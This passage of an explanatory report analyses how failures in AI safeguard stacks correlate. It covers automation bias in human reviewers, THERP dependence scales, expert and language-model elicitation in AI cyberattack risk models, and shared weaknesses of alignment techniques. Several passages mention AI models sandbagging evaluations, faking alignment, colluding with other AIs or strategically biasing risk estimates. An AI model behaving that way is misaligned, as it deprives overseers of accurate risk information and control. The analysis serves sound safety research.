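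*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern with false alarms. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable in both cases. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by automation bias, and Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest they are affected.

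A reviewer may recognise a problem and still follow the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw incorrect AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to match the AI. A harm tree's miss rate should therefore include cases where reviewers notice a problem but approve the result anyway.

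### The THERP scale

Nuclear analysts have long had to estimate how well one person checks another's work. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, provide a scale for this as part of THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. If a person acting independently fails with probability k, the probability of failing after an earlier failure is

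conditional miss rate = a + (1 − a) × k,

where a is the degree of dependence. At a = 0 the earlier failure makes no difference, and at a = 1 the second failure is certain. THERP has three levels in between. The table applies them to a reviewer who alone misses 10%, and the last column assumes that the refusal and the classifier fail independently of each other.

| Dependence | a | Reviewer misses after the classifier has missed | All three safeguards miss |
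|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 0.10% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 0.15% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 0.23% |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 0.55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1.0% |

Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a tax return. Someone who rechecks a sum by adding the same column in the same direction has high dependence. Adding in the other direction makes the dependence low but not zero, because a 3 that looked like an 8 the first time will probably look like one again. Starting afresh a day later removes the dependence for arithmetic but does not help much with an ambiguous instruction, which the person will probably misread the same way twice. A tax firm that works only from the customer's figures depends on them completely, so it cannot detect a believable false expense. A reviewer who sees only an AI summary is in the same position.

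The levels are conventions. Swain and Guttmann first tried dividing the range from zero to complete dependence into quarters, but rejected this because even low dependence then gave a result far above the result for independence. They chose the present values to give believable answers, called them "interim values", and advised analysts to use real data when they had it. Yang and Park (2026) say in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts have used the equations unchanged for over four decades.

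Yang and Park turn the formula round to estimate dependence from data:

a = (observed conditional miss rate − k) / (1 − k).

Yang and Park applied the method to student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. Across eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. These estimates cannot replace the old ones yet, because each rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and Yang and Park assumed a value for k instead of measuring it.

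The same formula can place Taib and colleagues' readers on the scale. With k at 29% and the conditional rate at 61%, a is 0.45, just below high dependence. Both rates come from the same readers and the same cancers, so the difficulty of those cancers does not inflate the estimate of reliance on the AI. The estimate is a rough one based on medians, from a task unlike reading chatbot answers. Still, an analyst without better data could reasonably start with high dependence for a reviewer who sees the AI's verdict, then check whether moderate or complete dependence would change the decision.

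A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) focuses more on how the dependence arises. According to NRC guidance, an analyst who finds two actions neither independent nor completely dependent can model how the first failure changes the context of the second. For an AI reviewer tool, the analyst might ask whether a false all-clear leaves the reviewer with less time or a different expectation of what the answer contains.

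### What AI assistance gains on average

The case for giving reviewers AI tools is that people miss a lot without them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also covered the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

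The same team had found this pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The result depended largely on which was better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combining the two gained 0.46 when the person was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was.

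A human reviewer may still be worth keeping in a safeguard stack despite these losses. In most of the experiments, a person and an AI give one joint answer, so the person can overrule the AI when the AI is right. A reviewer who can add blocks but not remove the classifier's blocks cannot overturn a correct block. The averages also combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, and they do not include the miss rate on cases that the AI got wrong.

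*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) provides data closer to what is needed for a harm tree. In the study, 66 law students checked debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Half the reviews came from students with an AI assistant, which recommended a verdict on each requirement and linked it to quotes in the court files. The cases contained 89 failures to meet a requirement. Calculated from the paper's detection rates, students without the assistant missed 22 of these failures (25%) and students with it missed 14 (16%). Students with the assistant were also 26% faster.

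Six of the eight extra catches concerned a single requirement, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The students accepted some wrong recommendations that they would probably have rejected on their own, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The task is well suited to AI help because finding a date in 55 pages takes much longer than checking a quote that contains it.

Mammography studies have also found benefits from AI. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports a study in which 12 radiologists read images from 150 women more accurately with AI. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites another, published a week after Taib and colleagues' paper, in which AI brought general radiologists' detection rate closer to specialists'. These results are compatible with Taib and colleagues', since a tool can help people on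 most cases and still make them less accurate on the ones it misses.

### When the help outweighs the lost independence

In the three-safeguard example, the classifier has already passed every harmful answer that reaches the reviewer, so its verdict is wrong on all of them. The reviewer should not see this verdict because, although it might save time or prevent false alarms, it cannot help them catch harmful answers.

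A second model could help, because it may recognise some of the answers that the classifier missed. Suppose it misses a share q of them. Let u be the reviewer's miss rate without help, g the rate when the second model gives a correct warning, and b the rate when it gives a false all-clear. With help, the reviewer misses

(1 − q) × g + q × b.

This is lower than u as long as

q < (u − g) / (b − g).

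In the next table, u is 10% and the reviewer's assumed miss rate after a correct warning is 2%. The values of b come from the THERP scale.

| Dependence on the second model | Miss rate after a false all-clear | Help lowers misses if the model misses less than |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14.5% | 64% |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 38% |
| High | 55% | 15% |
| Complete | 100% | 8% |

The guard model's miss rate, q, has to be its miss rate on harmful answers that got past the classifier. If the guard and the classifier each miss 10% of harmful answers overall, with a phi of 0.4, the guard misses 46% of the answers that got past the classifier. At high dependence, the reviewer then misses 26% of them, compared with 10% without help. If q were instead set to the guard's 10% miss rate on a benchmark, the reviewer's miss rate would appear to fall to 7.3%, and the guard would seem to pass.

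The developer could instead let the guard block answers itself and hide its verdicts from the reviewer. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the guard's, only 4.6% of the harmful answers get past both. This would cause more false alarms, because the reviewer no longer corrects the guard's mistaken blocks. A second person could check the blocked answers, but might release a harmful one by mistake.

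Improving the AI lowers q but may also raise b. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The developer therefore has to measure both q and b again after an upgrade.

The same trade-off arises when engineers use AI to look for hazards, which is how some harm trees may get their basic events. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models an engineer who would find 85% of hazards alone and an AI that finds 65%. Siddique assumes that an engineer who reads the AI's list first becomes worse at finding what it omits, because the engineer thinks within its categories, spends most of the time verifying it, and doubts any hazard that isn't on it. In the model, managers also cut the time available because the AI is fast.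 Together, these effects reduce the engineer's ability to find the missing hazards to a tenth of its usual level, and the pair finds only 68% of all hazards.

Siddique puts the break-even for the AI at 74%, but the paper's formula gives 84%. That error matters less than the paper's assumptions, because Siddique chose the values for illustration. Siddique assumes that the engineer keeps 10% of their usual ability to find hazards that the AI missed. Taib and colleagues' readers kept 55% of their usual ability on the cancers that the AI missed. With 55%, the engineer and the AI would together find 81% of hazards, and the break-even would be 72%. Reading the AI's list first would still do harm, but much less.

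### Reviewers who use AI without saying so

An analyst may label a branch "human review" even though the reviewer pastes each case into a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a detector of machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

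Those figures are too old and too specific to give a rate for reviewers in late 2026. Summarising text was an obvious job for a chatbot in 2023, whereas a reviewer choosing "harmful" or "harmless" has less typing to avoid. Professional reviewers may also be supervised more closely than anonymous workers paid by the task. But chatbots have since become much better and more widely used.

Even so, the old range shows how much hidden use could matter. Suppose that share of reviews copied a chatbot's verdict, and the other reviewers still missed 10% independently. If the chatbot missed every answer that the classifier missed, the reviewers' overall miss rate on those answers would be 40% to 51%. If the chatbot missed 46% of them, as in the earlier example (phi of 0.4), the overall rate would be 22% to 27%.

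Hidden use of AI tools can also spoil the tests that measure dependence. Developers often treat human labels as the correct answers. If some labellers copied a model that overlooks a type of harm, harmful answers of that type would enter the benchmark labelled as harmless, and safeguards that let them through would not be marked wrong. The safeguards would then look more accurate and more independent than they are.

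### Protecting the reviewer's judgement

The simplest remedy is for reviewers to decide before they see the AI's output. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and Pesapane recommends it to trainee radiologists as the easiest protection. People like it less than easier interfaces, according to *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), so a developer may have to enforce it. In Siddique's model, an engineer who finishes listing hazards before consulting the AI ends up with 90% of all the hazards, compared with 68% for one who consults the AI first, though these figures again rest on invented values.

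Having reviewers judge an answer before they see the AI's rating helps only if that first judgement counts. If a reviewer marks an answer as harmful, sees that the AI rated it safe and then changes the verdict, the verdict again depends on the AI. A developer can prevent this by recording the first judgement and having a different person resolve any disagreement.

Showing reviewers the raw evidence is more promising than showing them the AI's reasons. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant to make checking easier. It first looked for each quote in the original file and discarded any it could not find, and students could open the page itself. Reviewers still need access to the whole case, because checking a quote won't show them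 that the AI overlooked a different page.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants given a detailed log of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. With a new, clearer interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

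The display also matters in code review, where an AI may write the description that people rely on. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes such a system, warns that the AI could link a change to the wrong issue and the programmer might approve the link without checking it. The system would then analyse the change against the wrong issue and could assign reviewers with the wrong expertise. The analyst should put the false link in the tree as a common cause under both the AI analysis and the human review.

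Changing people's attitudes to AI may have little effect. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study, tested different ways of priming radiologists' attitudes before they read mammograms with AI and found no significant difference between the four groups. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Developers can also adjust the tool to miss less. Taib and colleagues favour this because readers seemed able to dismiss false alarms but not to recover from false reassurance. It slows readers down, since those in the study took 25 seconds over cases with no marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more.

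A developer can use seeded errors to test whether any of these remedies works on its own reviewers. It mixes harmful answers that the AI tool actually missed into the ordinary queue, with the tool's false all-clear attached. Other reviewers see the same answers without the tool. The miss rates of the first and second groups give b and k, which Yang and Park's formula converts into a degree of dependence. If reviewers miss 61 of 100 seeded answers, the 95% interval for b is about 51% to 71%, which is precise enough to tell high dependence from moderate. The seeded answers should be a small part of the queue, so that reviewers read as they normally do.

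## Expert judgement in published AI risk models

Analysts who model harms such as ransomware attacks rely mostly on experts' estimates of how often each step succeeds. Nobody can stage thousands of real attacks to measure these rates, whereas a developer can test a reviewer by planting errors in the queue and counting how many get through. Analysts also have to decide how to combine estimates of events that may depend on one another.

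### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks that range from amateur phishing to state espionage. Some papers cite it as Barrett and colleagues. The largest group of authors came from the research organisation SaferAI.

Each model estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The team used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, to divide each attempt into steps, such as getting into a network and stealing data.

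Every estimate assumes a particular level of AI capability, defined by the hardest task that the attacker's AI can complete on one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one risk model, in which criminals attack small businesses with ransomware. Each expert faced 50 questions in each of two rounds, covering ten quantities at five capability levels. For the other eight risk models, the team used a language model to simulate experts. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

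### Is the previous step enough?

For each step, the experts estimate

P(this step succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded and given the benchmark score).

Multiplying these numbers is much better than multiplying overall success rates, because each estimate applies to attackers who have already succeeded at earlier steps. The benchmark score is a shared parent of the steps, like the capability node described earlier.

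However, the exact rule requires each step's probability given *all* the earlier successes. Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the previous step's success alone is equivalent because the attack fails if any step fails, but that reason isn't enough. The shortcut is valid if nobody can complete a step without having completed all the earlier ones. It is also valid if an analyst who knows the score and that the previous step succeeded would not change the estimate after learning about the earlier steps.

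Suppose half of attackers are skilled. At steps one and three, skilled attackers succeed 90% of the time and unskilled ones 10%. At step two, every attacker has a 50% chance. The true chance of completing all three steps is 20.5%.

If attackers can reach step two only through step one, 90% of those who complete step two are skilled, and 82% of the group succeed at step three. The shortcut gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.82 = 20.5%, which is correct. But if attackers can complete step two without step one, only half of those who complete it are skilled, and 50% of them succeed at step three. The shortcut then gives 12.5%.

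The steps in the nine models need not follow the order of a real attack, and an attacker may use the same tactic several times, so the analyst can't take the first condition for granted. Experts may well have imagined an attacker who had already completed all the earlier steps, which would give the right answer. Naming those steps in each question would remove the doubt without adding any questions.

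The second condition is partly met because each model fixes the type of attacker and target as well as the score. But attackers of the same type still differ in skill, and a company with weak security at one step probably has weak security at the next.

### Dependence that the models leave out

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method behind the nine models. They considered using copulas, functions that join separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them, but decided against it for simplicity. They prefer to give events a common parent when they know the shared cause.

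A shared parent creates dependence only if its value is uncertain. A benchmark score that the analyst has fixed can't make the steps rise and fall together within that calculation. If the score is uncertain, each run of the simulation must draw it once and use that value for every step, as in the earlier two-model example. With two benchmarks, the simulation must draw the scores jointly because they are correlated.

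The score may also be wrong, because evaluators may fail to draw out everything a model can do or the model may deliberately do badly. Murray and colleagues call this a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk and expect it to matter more than any other parameter. The earlier five-step attack succeeded 0.6% of the time at one capability level and 7.6% at a higher one. If there is a 20% chance that the tests missed the higher level, the expected success rate is 2.0%, and about three quarters of that comes from the case in which they missed it.

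The team also leaves out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although it acknowledges that better odds would probably attract more attackers. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 100 attacks that have a 5% chance of success each and one with 300 that have a 15% chance each. The expected number of successes is 25, but multiplying the average number of attacks by the average chance of success gives 20. The nine models capture the part of this link that comes from changes in the benchmark score, because both quantities depend on it, but they omit any link that remains at a given score.

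The team assumes that alternative routes are independent, which overstates the risk if the same weakness opens more than one of them. The team doesn't assume this where an attacker can try only one route, and where two routes share a step, it calculates that step once.

The simulation handles disagreement between experts well, because each run takes all its values from one expert. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 20% chance and another gives each 40%. Using one expert per run gives an average of 0.53% for the whole attack, but averaging the experts at each step first would give 0.24%. Within one expert's ranges, though, the simulation draws each value separately. If an expert is unsure about all five steps for the same reason, such as not knowing how much AI helps in an unfamiliar network, the separate draws don't reflect that connection.

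### The case for keeping models simple

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of its authors also worked on the nine cyber models. According to the paper, most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified because an AI system's capabilities tend to rise together.

But they also explain why an analyst might reasonably leave dependence out. A model with five parameters has 10 pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Each correlation would be another uncertain number, and together they could add so much uncertainty that including them would defeat the purpose.

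This is a serious objection when the numbers come from experts. The nine who estimated the ransomware model already had 50 questions per round, and few people have any practice at estimating correlations. A full Bayesian network can require even more estimates, because it gives each event a probability for every combination of its parents' states. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 probabilities. Workshop participants doubted that such detail was worthwhile with so little data, since it can give a false sense of accuracy.

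Copulas need data as well. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance methods to AI services, points out that there are no historical losses from AI catastrophes for estimating how strongly extreme losses coincide. Analysts would have to borrow data from cloud outages and similar events.

Some decisions may not need the extra detail. Jackson and colleagues note that two models can give different damage estimates and still rank countermeasures in the same order. But dependence can also change the order. In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 missed fewer dangerous actions than the rule filter, but caught fewer of those that had got past the three Claude judges.

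### Testing the assumption with one number

These objections are convincing reasons not to estimate 45 separate correlations, but they don't justify setting all 45 to zero, which is also an estimate and often a poor one. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends treating independence as a substantive assumption and checking the effect of dependence whenever it could change the conclusion.

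An analyst can model dependence between steps with one extra number, the correlation between them. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Each step gets a score that is the sum of two random numbers, one shared by all the steps and one of its own, both drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. The step succeeds if its score is above zero. This is a simple Gaussian copula in which every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5.

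The answer can be calculated without simulation. All ten steps succeed only if the shared number is larger than the negative of each step's own number. The shared number and those ten negatives are 11 independent draws from the same curve, so the shared number is the largest one time in 11.

| Dependence between steps that each succeed 50% of the time | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1% | 0.1% |
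| One shared factor, correlation 0.5 | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Always succeed together (the upper bound) | 50% | 50% |

Whether the analyst needs to know more about how the steps are linked depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator will block an AI model if it gives attackers more than a 1% chance of completing the five-step attack. The model fails even if the steps are independent, and positive dependence would only raise that chance. If the limit were 60%, the model would pass however strongly the steps were linked. If it were 10%, the result would depend on the strength of the link, and the analyst would need evidence about it.

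The workshop participants proposed sensitivity analysis as a partial check on models that nobody can compare with real catastrophes. The usual method changes one probability at a time, so it would miss the effect of the shared factor. Increasing the probability of one of the ten steps from 50% to 60% raises the result only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while adding the shared factor raises it to 9.1%.

The value of 0.5 is only an example, and other copulas with the same correlation can give different results. The bounds don't depend on choosing a correlation or copula, but they can be too wide to be useful. Of the 11 scenarios in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, the one that left the dependence between groups of parameters open had the widest bounds on average. Even so, a regulator can see from a wide range that the model isn't yet enough to settle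 the question, and couldn't see that from a single figure based on independence.

### Language models as experts

Human experts are scarce. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts for the ransomware model, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight models, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each one. A human expert then checked whether the resulting values were plausible.

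The team compared the two panels on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger. Smaller disagreements can multiply to produce such a gap. For example, if two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. Nobody knows which panel is closer to the truth, because there are no outcomes to check against.

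The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. Their agreement is weak evidence, because one model played all five. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the five would be equivalent to only 1.2 independent experts under the formula for the effective number of judges.

Jackson and colleagues call the deeper problem "epistemic circularity", meaning that the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks the analyst is trying to measure. If language models underestimate how much language models help hackers, the risk estimates in all eight cyber models will be too low, and adding more simulated experts won't correct them. Jackson and colleagues also worry that a more capable model might recognise what its estimates are for and bias them strategically, though they give no example of this.

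Using models from many developers would reduce the first problem only if their errors differed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models a question from a 2023 survey of AI experts. Their answers are far from independent. The survey's results were already public, so some models may have been reproducing them from their training data.

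Human experts can share errors too, since they read the same reports, and a reviewer who sees a finished model may accept its numbers too readily. Murray and colleagues tested for the second problem by sending a reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had secretly replaced with false ones. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and subtler errors might have got through.

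Simulated experts are still useful for finding which estimates matter most, and Jackson and colleagues favour combining them with human oversight. An analyst who uses them should include a bias term shared by the whole panel and test how the results change when it is large. Treating the estimates' errors as independent would let them cancel out in the simulation, when they might all be in the same direction.

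### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses

Experts can also judge dependence directly, by asking which conditions would defeat several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai did this for seven techniques meant to make AI systems behave as their developers intend:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
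- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one.

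The table shows which of seven conditions could make each technique fail, according to Dung and Mai. "Cost" means developers will not accept the expense or lost performance. "Capability" means AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps. "Deception" means models learn early in training to pretend to share their developers' goals. "Narrow training" means training on one bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. "Checking" means judging work is not much easier than doing it. "Generalisation" means a model applies its safety training in dangerous ways in new situations.

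| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion between AIs | Narrow training | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
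| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows in the table and share all five of human feedback's weaknesses. These three techniques also fit most easily into current training, so Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is risky. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, which makes them a promising pair if developers can combine them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but both fail if developers won't commit the resources they need.

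The table's entries are reasoned judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some of their text is inconsistent with the table. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table has "no" for both. Changing those two entries would give iterated amplification four weaknesses instead of two, and it would share three with AI feedback instead of one. They also describe capability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table marks that entry as unclear.

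An analyst also cannot calculate phi from these rows, because the table does not give the probability of each condition or the chance that a technique fails when it occurs. Two techniques that share one weakness could fail together more often than two that share five, if that one condition is much more likely. The table is more useful as a list of candidate common causes. An analyst could place each cause under every technique marked "yes" for it and then try to quantify it.

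### What official guidance asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code does not specify which methods qualify, and researchers have not agreed on an answer. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit also leave most of the method unspecified. A company that assumed safeguards and attack steps were independent could therefore argue that it had followed common practice.

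Safety engineering is more demanding, because engineers in established industries have to identify shared causes of failure that could undermine a design (McDermid, Jia and Habli, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, 2025). They often present the result in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some researchers have proposed safety cases that rely on an AI adviser's assessment that another AI system is safe. McDermid and colleagues consider this especially prone to shared failures, and would want the adviser to be at least a different model with different training data.

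Numerical confidence in a safety case also depends on whether its parts are independent. If a case needs ten claims to be true and assessors are 95% confident in each, assuming independence gives 60% confidence in the whole case. Depending on how the claims are related, the right figure could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, so assuming independence is fairly cautious. But if a case offers three arguments, any one of which would be enough, and assessors are 90% confident in each, assuming independence gives 99.9%. If a mistake in one shared test would undermine all three arguments, the right figure could be only 90%.

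Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement in which regulators require developers to account for dependence, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. An auditor could start by asking for the probability of the top event calculated two ways, once assuming the steps are independent and once including a shared factor.
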